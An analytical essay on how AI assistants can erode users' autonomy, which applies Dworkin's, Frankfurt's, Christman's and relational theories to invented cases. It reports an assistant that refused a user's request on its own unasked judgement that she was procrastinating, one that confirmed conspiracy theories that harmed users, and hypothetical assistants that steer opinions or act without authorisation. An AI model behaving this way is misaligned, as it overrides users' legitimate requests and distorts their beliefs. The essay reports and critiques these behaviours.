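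The steered writer keeps effective control whether the outcome that matters is the words on the page or readers learning what she thinks, since the text matches her new opinion. This distinguishes her from a writer whose opinion stays the same while her assistant misrepresents it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* describes models, trained on nearly three million ratings of about 10,000 paragraphs, that move AI text back towards the writer's own stance. Such a tool could help the misrepresented writer but not the steered one, because it would faithfully express the opinion that her assistant had given her.

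All four claims are true if the cases are defined narrowly enough. The silent agent must take only reversible actions and report them promptly, the feed must already suit the user, the delegated letters must be routine, and the steered writer must be free to edit. These conditions are plausible, so the senses are separable. But many real cases won't fully meet them, and an assistant that damages one sense will often damage another.

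### Why satisfied users prove little

The sense of control differs from the rest because a user can notice its loss directly. If she feels like a bystander, she can say so. She may have no comparable sign that a slider is fake, that she can no longer draft a letter or that her opinions have changed. The silent agent case is the only one in the table where the sense of control is certain to disappear.

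Real users show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues found people who came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and who ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Someone in this position could truthfully report in a survey that she was satisfied with the assistant and felt in control of her life.

Her approval would reveal little about whether the assistant had steered her. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assistant has steered 100 of its 1,000 users, and 60 per cent of the steered users give it a thumbs up, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Then 60 steered users and 450 others approve, so about 12 per cent of the approving users have been steered, compared with 10 per cent of all users. A developer who took approval as a sign that a user had not been steered would be wrong, though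 only slightly, because users who approve are a little more likely to have been steered.

People may also give themselves too much credit for being in control. When Lukoff and colleagues asked about features of the YouTube app, users credited their own willpower for feeling in control in 28 answers, but blamed it for a lack of control in only one. The researchers suggest this is a self-serving bias. They also note that a radicalising video can make viewers feel as if they have uncovered a hidden conspiracy, so viewers could feel more agency while understanding the facts less well.

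Satisfaction doesn't even measure the feeling of control very well, because people don't always want more control. Lukoff and colleagues also held design sessions with 13 YouTube users. When these users had a specific aim, such as cooking a recipe, they wanted more control than the app gave them. When they only wanted to relax, they preferred to let the app choose, so a user may be satisfied while feeling little control.

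Complaints are more informative than approval. Claude users who regretted what they had sent gave low ratings, which suggests that feedback can reveal a failure of self-congruence once someone has noticed it. Developers should investigate such complaints, but a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that users have kept their skills or their values.

### How one loss can lead to another

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the senses are separate only at a given moment. Over time, a user who can no longer do a task may become unable to check whether the assistant has done it properly. She then has to take more of its work on trust, which makes her easier to steer.

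Consider Ruth, an invented journalist who writes a weekly column on local politics.

| Month | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| January | Ruth writes alone, and an assistant checks her spelling | Nothing |
| March | It drafts from her detailed notes, and she rewrites about half | Nothing yet, though she practises less |
| June | She gives it only a topic and an opinion. During an outage, she takes twice as long to write a worse column | Self-sufficiency falls |
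| September | She reads its summaries instead of council reports. She asks for a column opposing a new bypass and approves one that only calls for a delay | Effective control falls |
| November | After months of summaries that stress the benefits of new roads, she supports the bypass | Identity probably suffers |
| December | It starts choosing topics and submitting columns itself, leaving her an hour to withdraw each one | Sense of control falls |

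Ruth first complains in December. If her newspaper had surveyed her every month until then, she would have said she was satisfied. November is the most debatable entry, because she might have been wrong about the bypass and learned something. The change would count against the assistant if she would have kept her old opinion after seeing what the summaries left out.

Each step in Ruth's year is plausible, but there is little evidence that each leads to the next. It is uncertain whether an experienced writer like Ruth would lose much skill. *Reactive Writers* suggests that people who rely on AI may become more passive and more open to its biases at the same time, but notes that researchers have largely studied these two effects separately.

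Sharma and colleagues provide some indirect support. When users seemed more dependent on Claude, their conversations more often had the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, and that potential more often turned into actual distortion. This doesn't show that dependence made people easier to steer, because a personal crisis could cause someone both to lean on an assistant and to judge its advice badly. The same AI model also rated both dependence and distortion from the same transcripts, so a dramatic conversation might have scored highly on each.

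The study also found that in most of the groups of conversations where Claude might have distorted users' beliefs, the problem escalated as the conversation went on, but where users had handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, it more often stayed at the same level. A single conversation can't show what happens over a year, but these results give no reason to expect that everyone who delegates decisions will delegate more and more.

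The assisted decider shows that a person can depend on others for a task without becoming easier to steer. She may never be able to dress herself, but she can see whether she is wearing the shirt she asked for. Losing the ability to do something makes a person easier to steer only if it also takes away her ability to judge the result. Ruth's skill at drafting probably mattered less than her habit of reading council reports, because she needed the reports to catch a misleading column.

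Ruth could also have broken the chain by writing one column a month alone and continuing to read the reports for topics she cared about. A second assistant could have compared her instructions with each draft and told her that "oppose" had become "delay". It would have helped less with the summaries if it had the same slant as the first.

The objection doesn't show that the senses are one thing, because losing a skill can cause a loss of control only if the two are distinct. But it does count against a developer's plan to protect one sense and ignore the rest. It is also a reason to pay attention early to self-sufficiency, which in a case like Ruth's falls months before the user feels that anything is wrong.

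### Giving up control now to have more later

Users can also benefit over time. Bennett and colleagues found three papers in which restricting people's autonomy seemed, paradoxically, to increase it. These were the YouTube study, a paper on couples with memory problems, and a paper on a programme for men who had abused their partners.

Some of the YouTube users wanted protection from videos they enjoyed, because watching them would have conflicted with their longer-term goals. Three of them liked being able to mark a video "Not interested", including one who used it on tempting videos that weren't educational. Economists call an arrangement that restricts someone's later choices for the sake of such goals a *commitment device*. One example is an app that locks its user out of social media until six o'clock.

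The locked-out user has less effective control over the next few hours but more over whether she finishes her work this week, and her week fits her values better. The restriction can both reduce and increase her autonomy because the loss and the gain involve different periods or different senses of the word.

Studies of couples show that it matters who sets a restriction. In *Realizing Choice*, McDonald, Larsen and colleagues watched couples choose online safety settings when one or both partners had memory concerns. The couples wanted to monitor each other to protect shared assets, but also to leave each other some freedom. In a related study, *Building for ‘We’*, McDonald and Mentis (2021) found that couples wanted settings that protected both partners instead of singling one out for supervision. They were open to stricter monitoring if they could decide which activities would trigger it.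 A restriction set this way reduces someone's control over a particular purchase or website but leaves her some control over the rules.

Partners may reach an agreement without having an equal say in it. Khoo, McDonald and Mentis (2025), in *Negotiating Choice in Online Safeguards for Older Couples with Memory Concerns*, observed couples choosing safeguards together. The couples collaborated closely, but the partners did not take equal turns, and they often followed patterns from long before the memory problems began. Khoo and colleagues conclude that designers should support exploration and negotiation instead of aiming for equal discussion and explicit agreement. They are probably right that strict turn-taking would feel artificial after forty years of marriage. But a wife who has always left decisions about money to her husband may accept a restriction she dislikes. Letting her revisit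 it privately would give her some protection without requiring the couple to take strict turns.

The programme for abusive men, by contrast, deliberately limited their meaningful choices. According to Bennett and colleagues, this was meant to make the men reconsider who they were and take responsibility for what they had done. The men may have benefited in the long run, but protecting their partners is reason enough for the restriction. Calling every justified restriction a form of autonomy support would hide the fact that some restrictions serve other people.

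An assistant can misuse the idea in the same way, because almost any refusal can be presented as an investment in the user's future autonomy. *When History Overrides Intent* describes a user who asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, decided that the user was procrastinating, and refused. It may have been right, but nobody had asked it to watch for procrastination. By contrast, another assistant in the paper refused to write complete code because the programmer had told it at the start not to.

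A user's earlier instruction doesn't always settle what the assistant should do later. If she asks her assistant in January to keep her off news sites during working hours, and asks for the news one morning in March, she may be giving in to the temptation she foresaw. She may also have changed her mind, or she may need the news because a flood is heading for her street. The assistant can't reliably tell which is true from a one-line request. It would do better to ask in January how she wants to lift the restriction, so that she decides in advance how much it should resist. She might choose, for example, to confirm the request after ten minutes, with an immediate exception for emergencies.

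A developer who wants to restrict users for the sake of their later autonomy also needs evidence that the restriction works. In their review, Bennett and colleagues found no paper that compared outcomes such as well-being or sense of self before and after people used a technology, or followed them over the long term. Lukoff and colleagues asked people which designs they would prefer, but acknowledge that people might behave differently when a tempting video is in front of them. Until longer studies exist, the case for a restriction depends mainly on whether the user chose it and can end it.

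## Gerald Dworkin's procedural account and its verdicts on the cases

If someone manipulated a user into choosing a restriction, her choice is weak evidence of her autonomy. Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice a person's own, and Gerald Dworkin gave one of the most influential answers. He proposed a *procedural account*, a theory on which a choice is autonomous because of how the person reached or endorsed it, whatever its content.

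Gerald Dworkin wrote *The nature of autonomy* (1988), the first chapter of his book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*. He is not the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose work he discusses in the chapter. In the book's preface, he recalls that he first used the term "autonomy" in an essay on applied ethics, when people were concerned about psychosurgery, subliminal advertising and drug therapy. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, had asked him to help examine the ethics of different ways of influencing people. So his interest in autonomy grew out of a problem close to that of the steered writer, whose assistant shifts her opinions without her noticing.

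### From identification to reflection

Dworkin's theory starts from the same idea as a 1971 paper in which Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Suppose a woman wants to check her phone at dinner and wishes she didn't want to. Her desire to check it is a *first-order desire*, a desire to do something, and her wish to be rid of that desire is a *second-order desire*, a desire about another desire.

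Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person is autonomous only when she *identifies* with what motivates her, or roughly, accepts it as part of herself. The woman at dinner doesn't identify with her urge to check her phone. Dworkin also required *procedural independence*, which means that nothing may influence a person's identification "in ways which make the process of identification in some way alien" to her (quoted in John Christman's *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, 1988). If a hypnotist made the woman happy with her phone habit, she would identify with it but still not be autonomous.

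By 1988 Dworkin had changed his mind about identification. In his book, he defines autonomy as "a second-order capacity of persons to reflect critically" on their first-order desires, and to accept those desires or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. On this definition, the woman at dinner can be autonomous while her habit annoys her, as long as she can ask whether she wants to live this way and try to act on the answer.

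One of his reasons, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*, was that a brainwasher interferes with a person's ability to make or reject identifications, not with the identifications themselves. He also thought identification was too brief. A person can identify with a desire in the morning and reject it by the afternoon, whereas autonomy describes a way of living.

John Scott, in a doctoral thesis on autonomy and informed consent, points out another weakness of Dworkin's 1981 test. He imagines a young woman who wants to take the contraceptive pill but, because of her Catholic upbringing, wishes she didn't want to. She could pass the test by dropping that wish just to end the conflict, even though her values hadn't changed. Scott also notes that a slave could have passed it without being able to carry out any of his decisions. In 1988 Dworkin added a modest requirement of effective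 control, saying that autonomy includes some ability to alter one's preferences and "make them effective in one's actions".

Vice objects that, on Dworkin's account, a person could have a capacity for reflection, never use it, and still count as autonomous. But she also quotes Dworkin as wanting to know what it means "to have a certain capacity and exercise it", and *The value of autonomy*, the second chapter of his book, argues for the value of exercising autonomy. The fairest reading is probably that an autonomous person reflects on her desires, but not every time one of them moves her. Someone who thought hard about eating meat ten years ago needn't think about it again at every meal. On this reading, an assistant could reduce its user's autonomy by giving her fewer occasions to reflect, even if she kept the capacity to do so.

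### Independence, liberty and time

Procedural independence means that nothing has subverted a person's reflection. Dworkin's examples of subversion are hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. Substantive independence means that other people don't constrain or direct her decisions. A nun who took a vow of obedience after years of careful thought has procedural independence but little substantive independence. Dworkin requires only the procedural kind, so he can count her as autonomous.

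Other philosophers would hesitate to call the nun autonomous. Dworkin's 2009 review of James Stacy Taylor's *Practical Autonomy and Bioethics* reports Taylor's view that an autonomous person does not act under others' direction in the way a soldier acts under his officers'. The nun would seem to fail that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the risk that, under such a requirement, only ways of life acceptable to a particular theorist will count as autonomous.

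Autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are her own, also differs from liberty, which is the absence of obstacles to acting on them. Christman gives the example of someone who acts freely on a desire that a hypnotist planted in her. She has liberty, but the desire isn't hers. Odysseus, by contrast, gave up his liberty to carry out his own plan when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The user whose app locks her out of social media until six o'clock is doing something similar. The two ideas still overlap in Dworkin's 1988 account, because a person whom others constantly thwart can't make her preferences effective.

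Dworkin described autonomy as a feature of a person's life that observers can assess only over an extended period. He also accepted that promoting long-term autonomy might require sacrificing it in the short term. Scott finds this hard to reconcile with respect for people's decisions. He describes a woman with leukaemia who understands the risks but postpones a bone marrow transplant because the treatment would make her infertile and she wants a child. If her doctors could override her to protect her future autonomy, respect for autonomy would permit the kind of paternalism it usually forbids. Dworkin's remark does not commit him to this, since it leaves open who may decide on the sacrifice, and Odysseus made that decision himself.

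This long view also makes the theory hard to apply. *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* (Walker, 2008) argues that the conceptually adequate notions of autonomy lack the practical applications that medical ethics needs. A developer has the same difficulty, because one response from an assistant seldom changes the character of a user's life. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia article notes that philosophers also apply the term "autonomy" to particular traits and motives. A smoker may be autonomous in general and still be unable to control her smoking. A developer could likewise ask whether a particular opinion is a user's own without assessing the user's whole life.

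### Frankfurt's commitment and Christman's history

Frankfurt kept identification at the centre of his theory and later required it to be *wholehearted*. A person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire when she commits to it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the origin of the desire doesn't matter on this view. A woman who is wholehearted about sailing is autonomous whether she got her love of it from her father or from an advertisement.

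In Christman's theory, whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how the desire developed. In the 1991 version that Scott quotes, she is autonomous if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it.

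Scott illustrates the test with two patients who both refuse a blood transfusion and differ only in how they came to that choice. One is a Jehovah's Witness who did not resist the development of her religious objection, so Christman would regard her refusal as autonomous. The other has an irrational phobia of needles. Her refusal would fail the test if the phobia prevented her from reflecting, or if she would have resisted the phobia had she seen it developing.

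The historical test also has awkward cases. Suppose a boy's parents forced him to practise the piano for years, and he now loves playing but may still resent their methods. The test would be too strict if this resentment meant that his love of the piano wasn't his own. The later version handles this case better, since he can resent the lessons without feeling alienated from the music.

### Objections and replies

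If a first-order desire is a person's own because she endorses it with a second-order desire, something must make the second-order desire her own too. She could endorse it with a third-order desire, but the third would need a fourth, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the *regress objection*. If the series stops somewhere, her autonomy seems to depend on a desire she never endorsed.

Frankfurt replied that a person can stop evaluating her desires without being arbitrary if she has no reservations and believes that further accurate inquiry wouldn't change her mind. Similarly, someone who has added up a bill twice and got the same total can reasonably stop checking. Christman objected that a hypnotist could implant a desire along with an instruction to stay committed to it, even if the victim later learned about the hypnosis. The victim would have no reservations, but few people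 would call her autonomous.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's "structural" response to the regress with the "procedural" response of Dworkin and Christman, who attach conditions to how a person's reflection took place. To accept a jury's verdict, people need to know that nobody bribed the jurors, but they don't need a second jury to approve it. Irving Thalberg objected that procedural independence only restarts the regress, because each act of identification would have to be autonomous too. The jury comparison suggests he was wrong, because freedom from hypnosis is a fact about what caused a person's reflection and doesn't require her to approve of anything further.

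This reply answers the regress only if Dworkin can say which causes are acceptable. The *manipulation objection* is that a person's desires can meet all the conditions even though someone else instilled them. Christman describes a woman whose upbringing led her to see a subservient domestic life as her true calling. Feminist critics have developed such cases into a broader attack on theories that ignore the content of people's choices. Dworkin can reply that the woman's upbringing subverted her reflection. But all parents influence their children's values before the children can reflect on them, so he needs a way to distinguish her upbringing from an ordinary one.

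In his book's epilogue, Dworkin calls a better understanding of procedural independence perhaps the most crucial task that remained. His rough suggestion is that some influences interfere with the rationality of a person's higher-order reflection and others don't. We think of another person as responsible for someone's reasoning when he has reached a conclusion through hypnosis or deception, but not when he has relied on true information and rational inquiry.

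Scott suggests instead presuming that a person's higher-order desires are independent unless something on a list influenced them. The list includes lying, coercive persuasion and manipulation that the person actively resists. It would be easy to use, but it would miss most of what worries people about AI assistants, because users can't resist an influence they haven't noticed.

Another objection is that "identification" is ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging a desire as one's own, an addict can identify with a craving that controls her. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too demanding. As Christman puts it, "I would have to be perfect (in my own eyes)" to be autonomous. Vice adopts Bernard Berofsky's middle position, that a person can *appropriate* a motive without endorsing it. A man may wish he were less competitive but regretfully accept that competitiveness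 is part of who he is. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, also argues for two distinct forms of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy.

Dworkin's 1988 definition partly avoids the problem, since it requires that a person be able to reflect on her desires, not that she approve of them. But someone deeply at odds with her own motives might then still count as autonomous. Dworkin could reply that she also needs some ability to change those motives, which a person whose motives feel like alien forces may lack.

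Even with a clear definition, researchers would struggle to find out what people endorse. In *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, Wakeman cites psychological research suggesting that people lack introspective access to their own mental processes. A user may sincerely report that she has thought about her reliance on an assistant and approves of it, when her approval comes from habit.

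### Applying the theories to the six cases

None of these philosophers discussed AI assistants, so the verdicts below extend theories they built for other purposes. "Dworkin" here refers to his 1988 account.

| Case | Dworkin | Frankfurt | Christman |
|---|---|---|---|
| False setting | Small loss of autonomy, larger loss of liberty | Autonomous | Autonomous but less free |
| Lost skill | Autonomous if nothing subverted her decision to delegate | Autonomous if wholehearted | Autonomous if she would accept how she came to delegate |
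| Silent agent | Autonomous if she can review and change the arrangement | Autonomous if wholehearted about the arrangement | Autonomous, though the agent may violate her rights |
| Steered writer | Unclear | Autonomous if wholehearted | Depends on how she would react to learning what happened |
| Assisted decider | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Full deferrer | Autonomous if she still reviews her deference | Autonomous if wholehearted | Depends on how she came to defer |

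Feeling in control and being able to manage alone count for little in these verdicts. Both can matter indirectly, because a user may care about them or need them in order to reflect. But a person who willingly delegates most of her life can still be autonomous, as long as her willingness is her own.

In the *false setting* case, the user wants fewer celebrity posts. The fake slider mainly prevents her from getting what she wants, but the desire is still her own. Christman treats freedom as the absence of restraints on carrying out one's autonomously formed desires, so he could say that she is autonomous but less free. Dworkin could object more strongly, because he requires that people can make their preferences effective, though one fake slider hardly affects a whole life. The slider would matter more if it misled her about herself. A user who blamed herself for the mismatch, as some of Vaccaro's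 participants did, might conclude that she must secretly like celebrity gossip, and the deception would then have affected her reflection on her desires as well as her feed.

The user in the *lost skill* case is autonomous on all three theories if her decision to delegate was her own. Dworkin doesn't object to losing a skill as such. He would have more reason for concern if the assistant's developer had hidden the likely effect on her writing, because he thinks deception subverts reflection. He would also have reason for concern if she had used writing to work out what she thought, since losing the skill could then weaken her capacity to reflect. Her later contentment wouldn't settle the matter. Christman cites Jon Elster's distinction between deliberately reshaping one's desires to fit one's limits and "sour grapes", where a person stops wanting something merely because she can't have it.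 If the user says after two years that she never cared about writing, that could be her considered view, or she could have stopped caring merely because she lost the skill.

The *silent agent* acts as its user would have wanted, so feeling like a bystander doesn't by itself reduce her autonomy. But if she dislikes the feeling, she has a preference about the arrangement, and on Dworkin's account she needs some ability to act on it. That requires being able to change how the assistant works, as well as to reverse its individual actions.

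She may have a complaint even if she keeps all her autonomy. Christman distinguishes the psychological condition of governing oneself from the *right* to have others respect it. In his example, parents secretly buy their adolescent daughter's clothes, and even her car, to surprise her. They don't stop her from reflecting on her tastes, but they treat her as though she couldn't choose adequately for herself. A silent agent that its user never authorised would treat her in much the same way. This is one of the few places where the theory can explain why guessing correctly what someone wants isn't enough.

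The *assisted decider* is the easiest case. She reflects on her desires, forms her own plans and carries them out through her assistant. If the assistant stopped working, she would keep her capacity for reflection but lose much of her ability to carry out her decisions. This can count as a loss of autonomy under Dworkin's 1988 account, but not under his 1981 formula. The later version therefore gives a developer a reason to keep her assistant reliable, but no reason to make her do things herself.

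### The steered writer

The three theories disagree most about the steered writer. For Frankfurt, if she is wholeheartedly committed to the values behind her new opinion, they are hers, even though an assistant selected the arguments that led her to it. This seems wrong to many people for the same reason as in the hypnosis case, although Frankfurt could point out that everyone's opinions depend on which arguments they happen to have come across.

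Christman would ask what she would have thought if she had watched the change happen. If someone showed her a record of the suggestions and the arguments they left out, she might say that she would have reached the same view anyway, or she might feel that the assistant had used her. On his test, the opinion is hers only in the first case. But she would be judging the record with the outlook that the assistant had helped to form. A writer who has come to love social media may find nothing troubling in a one-sided case for it. Christman can reply that the steering inhibited her reflection, which would make her acceptance worthless. But he would then need to know whether a biased selection of arguments inhibits reflection, the same question Dworkin left open.

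Dworkin's distinction doesn't clearly settle the case because what the assistant did falls between his examples. It didn't hypnotise her, and everything it suggested may have been true. She weighed the suggestions herself and rejected those she disagreed with. But the assistant chose which suggestions she weighed, and a selection can mislead even when every point in it is true.

Taylor's rule, as Dworkin describes it in his review, is more exact. A decision isn't autonomous if another agent affected the information behind it in order to produce that decision, the person didn't know how, and she decided as the agent intended. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants persuaded by the biased suggestions would fail this test, because the researchers had set up the assistant to argue for one side. A writer whose assistant had acquired the same bias by accident would pass, since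 nobody intended her to reach any particular view. The rule therefore makes a writer's autonomy depend on a developer's intention, which matters more for deciding whom to blame than whether her opinion is her own.

Dworkin's idea of interference with rational reflection doesn't depend on intention, which makes it better suited to accidental bias, but it does need a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia article argues that a plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous. If every unnoticed bias in someone's sources made her opinions not her own, hardly anyone would qualify. A reasonable way to apply Dworkin's account would be to ask how much the assistant narrowed what the user considered, whether she had reason to suspect it, and how easily she could have found the missing arguments. A writer who sees one biased suggestion and reads widely keeps her procedural independence,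 but someone who gets nearly all her information from one assistant and believes it to be neutral may not. The account gives no definite answer about many users between these two cases.

### The full deferrer

On Dworkin's account, the full deferrer, who willingly follows her assistant's judgement on every matter, can count as autonomous, because the account places no limits on what an autonomous person may want. He accepted that someone could autonomously choose to live at another's command, even as a slave.

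Deferring can also be a reasonable choice. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* gives the example of a woman who has failed to find a suitable husband or a satisfying career, and who knows that people are much happier with marriages and jobs that experts choose for them. If she let the experts choose, she would be acting on evidence about how to get what she wants, so delegating wouldn't show that she had stopped thinking for herself.

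But "every matter" could include whether to go on deferring. One user might review how her life has gone each year and decide for herself whether to continue, while another asks the assistant whether she should continue and accepts its answer. Dworkin can count the first user as autonomous, since she still reflects on her preference to defer and can change it. The second may once have chosen deference freely, but she now leaves that reflection to the assistant. Because Dworkin's account assesses people over long periods, it would be hard to call her life autonomous if the arrangement lasted for most of her adulthood.

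Frankfurt would have less reason to distinguish the two users, because both could be wholehearted. Christman would look at how each came to want to defer. A lonely user whose assistant had spent months telling her that her judgement was poor might well have resisted the process if she had noticed it. If she had deferred because the assistant's advice had repeatedly turned out better than her own judgement, she would probably have no objection. Even then, his test would apply again to each new value that she acquired from the assistant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his theory runs into difficulty when someone freely chooses to give up her autonomy. The theory can show that she made the original choice autonomously, but this doesn't settle whether she lives autonomously afterwards.

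Vice thinks lives of this kind show that procedural tests are inadequate. One of her main examples is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who devotes himself to serving an English lord and trusts his judgement on major political questions. She argues that Stevens meets both of Dworkin's 1981 conditions but clearly isn't autonomous. A defender of the 1988 account could answer that Stevens rarely examines his loyalty, so he has a capacity he fails to exercise. That answer is plausible for Stevens, but it wouldn't apply to a butler who had examined his loyalty every year with an open mind and kept it. Dworkin would have to accept that butler as autonomous, even if he decided very little of his life for himself.

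## Relational and substantive accounts and their verdicts on the cases

A butler who examines his loyalty every year and keeps it counts as autonomous on Dworkin's account. Many feminist philosophers think a theory with that result leaves something out, and the case they discuss most is Thomas Hill's *Deferential Wife*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes her, she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job, but he does not defer to her in return. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She seems to have no doubts about this role, so she is apparently autonomous on Frankfurt's theory.

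Feminist writers at first distrusted the idea of autonomy, which they associated with the "self-made man" who needs nobody. Later ones concluded that they needed the idea to explain what is wrong with oppression, and set out to rework it. A *relational account* holds that social relations increase or reduce a person's autonomy, or are part of what autonomy is. Many relational accounts respond to procedural theories such as Dworkin's, but some are procedural themselves. A philosopher can hold both that autonomy consists in reflecting properly on one's desires and that people learn to reflect from parents, teachers and friends.

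### Two distinctions

Suppose two women decide, after equally careful thought, to be submissive housewives. One could leave her marriage, and the other lives in a society where she couldn't. Serene Khader (2020) takes this example from Marina Oshana in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*. On a *causal* account, social conditions matter only through their effects on the women's ability to reflect, so if they reflect equally well, they are equally autonomous. On a *constitutive* account, the right social conditions are part of autonomy, so the woman who could leave is more autonomous.

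Accounts also differ in how much they require beyond a good process of reflection. A procedural account requires nothing more. A *weakly substantive* account adds that the person must have certain attitudes toward herself, such as self-respect, but lets her choose anything she likes. A *strongly substantive* account holds that some choices, such as choosing to be a slave, cannot be autonomous because of their content.

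Hill's account is strongly substantive. He thinks the wife fails to treat herself as her husband's moral equal, and that this mistake makes her deference non-autonomous. Susan Babbitt argues instead that an autonomous life is in the wife's objective interests. Babbitt thinks better information wouldn't help the wife see this, because servility has become part of who she is. The usual objection to both accounts is that they confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well, since people often make immoral and self-defeating choices that are clearly their own.

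### Reflection and the skills it needs

Marilyn Friedman's account is procedural and causal. She considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Abuse makes the woman's reflections less likely to reveal what she really cares about, but they still can. If staying does express her deepest commitments, her choice passes the threshold for autonomy, though Friedman considers her less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. An observer can therefore respect the woman's decision while recognizing that something is wrong with her situation.

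Diana Meyers thinks of autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. People can use these skills well when making single decisions and poorly when deciding the course of their lives. A girl who grows up assuming that she will marry and have children may be good at deciding what to study or whom to trust, but never seriously ask whether she wants to be a mother. Other people can strengthen these skills without dictating what someone decides. Meyers describes education programmes about female genital cutting that invited women to explore their own feelings and to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture.

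Her distinction is useful for judging assistants because the number of decisions left to a user is a poor guide to how important those decisions are. An assistant could let a user choose among three flats, three removal firms and three moving dates without ever raising the question of whether to move.

Critics reply that skilled reflection can leave a harmful norm in place. Paul Benson describes an 18-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she might not have resisted them even if she had watched herself absorb them, in which case she would pass Christman's test.

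### Self-worth and answering for oneself

Benson responds by requiring that autonomous people have a sense of their own worth. In his best-known example, a passionate, excitable woman is married to a doctor who treats her temperament as a sign of mental illness. She trusts him, and the medical establishment shares his view, so she comes to believe it. She can still reason well, but she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does, and Benson concludes that she has lost her autonomy.

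A capable assistant could have the same effect as the doctor. If it corrects a user's plans every day and is usually right, she may reasonably conclude that she is a poor planner, and then unreasonably conclude that she is unfit to decide anything. Carolyn McLeod's account helps to separate these conclusions, because it holds that autonomy requires self-trust only to the extent that the self-trust is justified. A person who accepts that software reads X-rays better than she does has judged her own competence accurately. If she also stops trusting her sense of whether she is happy at work, she has probably underestimated herself.

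Benson's self-worth requirement doesn't settle every case either. It may not exclude the student, since she may feel entirely competent to explain and defend her beauty routine by the standards she accepts.

For Andrea Westlund, an autonomous person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two women who both accept a subordinate position because of their fundamentalist beliefs. Only one is prepared to listen and respond to critics, and only she is autonomous, even if the critics never convince her. Westlund places no limits on what a person may believe, so her account is procedural. It is also constitutive, because she treats being ready to answer to others as part of autonomy itself. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly not count as autonomous on this account, since any reasons she gave would be her husband's.

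Natalie Stoljar, in *Answerability* (2018), objects that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. A woman whose family never lets her out of the house might defend her faith well to every visitor. She would be answerable for her beliefs, but her family would still decide where she went.

### Power over one's own life

In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) rejects theories of autonomy based only on a person's psychology. On her account, an autonomous person has actual power and authority over matters of basic importance to her life, within a framework of values that she has set for herself. Even a contented medieval serf lacked this power, because his lord controlled the routine business of his life. Oshana writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient".

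On Oshana's account, a person can have any desire and still be autonomous. A released prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous as long as he is free and able to reason. He would lose his autonomy by returning, because other people would then run his life.

Oshana's account makes effective control part of autonomy itself. On Frankfurt's theory, a woman whose decisions never have any effect can still be autonomous, though frustrated, but on Oshana's she can't be if the decisions concern important parts of her life. However, Oshana assesses a whole life, while effective control in HCI research can concern a single letter or setting. If an assistant ignores a user's choice of font, she loses effective control over the font but almost no autonomy.

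Catriona Mackenzie, who sympathises with Oshana's aim, thinks the account is too strong. People living under severe oppression still make plans and hold to commitments that are clearly their own, and it seems wrong to say that they don't govern themselves. Meyers similarly points to rebels who flourish by defying the rules around them. Oshana can reply that a rebel may have an admirable character but very little power over her life, but then the two sides seem to be using "autonomy" to mean different things.

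### Mackenzie's three dimensions and the HCI senses

Mackenzie reaches roughly that conclusion in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). She argues that philosophers have talked past one another by treating autonomy as a single thing with one set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She divides it into three dimensions, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree.

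| Dimension | What it requires | Nearest HCI sense |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom and real opportunities to make and carry out important choices | Effective control |
| Self-governance | Skills of reflection and self-control, and values that are one's own | Identity |
| Self-authorisation | Regarding oneself as entitled to decide and able to answer for it, which usually depends on recognition from others | None |

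Self-determination is broader than effective control. It includes political liberties and an adequate range of worthwhile options, most of which no assistant can supply. A user whose only options are two bad jobs lacks that range even if an assistant carries out her every instruction perfectly. Self-governance matches identity more closely, since it covers whether a choice fits a person's values and how she came to hold them. But it also requires imagination and emotional understanding, which the HCI scheme doesn't list under identity.

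Self-authorisation and the sense of control both concern how a person sees herself, but she can have either without the other. The owner of a small hotel may feel like a bystander while her manager runs it, without doubting that the decisions are hers to make. The doctor's wife in Benson's example can feel that she is moving her own hands when she writes a letter, and still doubt that she is fit to decide what it should say. The "perceived autonomy" in *AI-Mediated Self* is not quite the same as self-authorisation either, because someone can feel free to do as she likes and still think her opinion counts for less than other people's.

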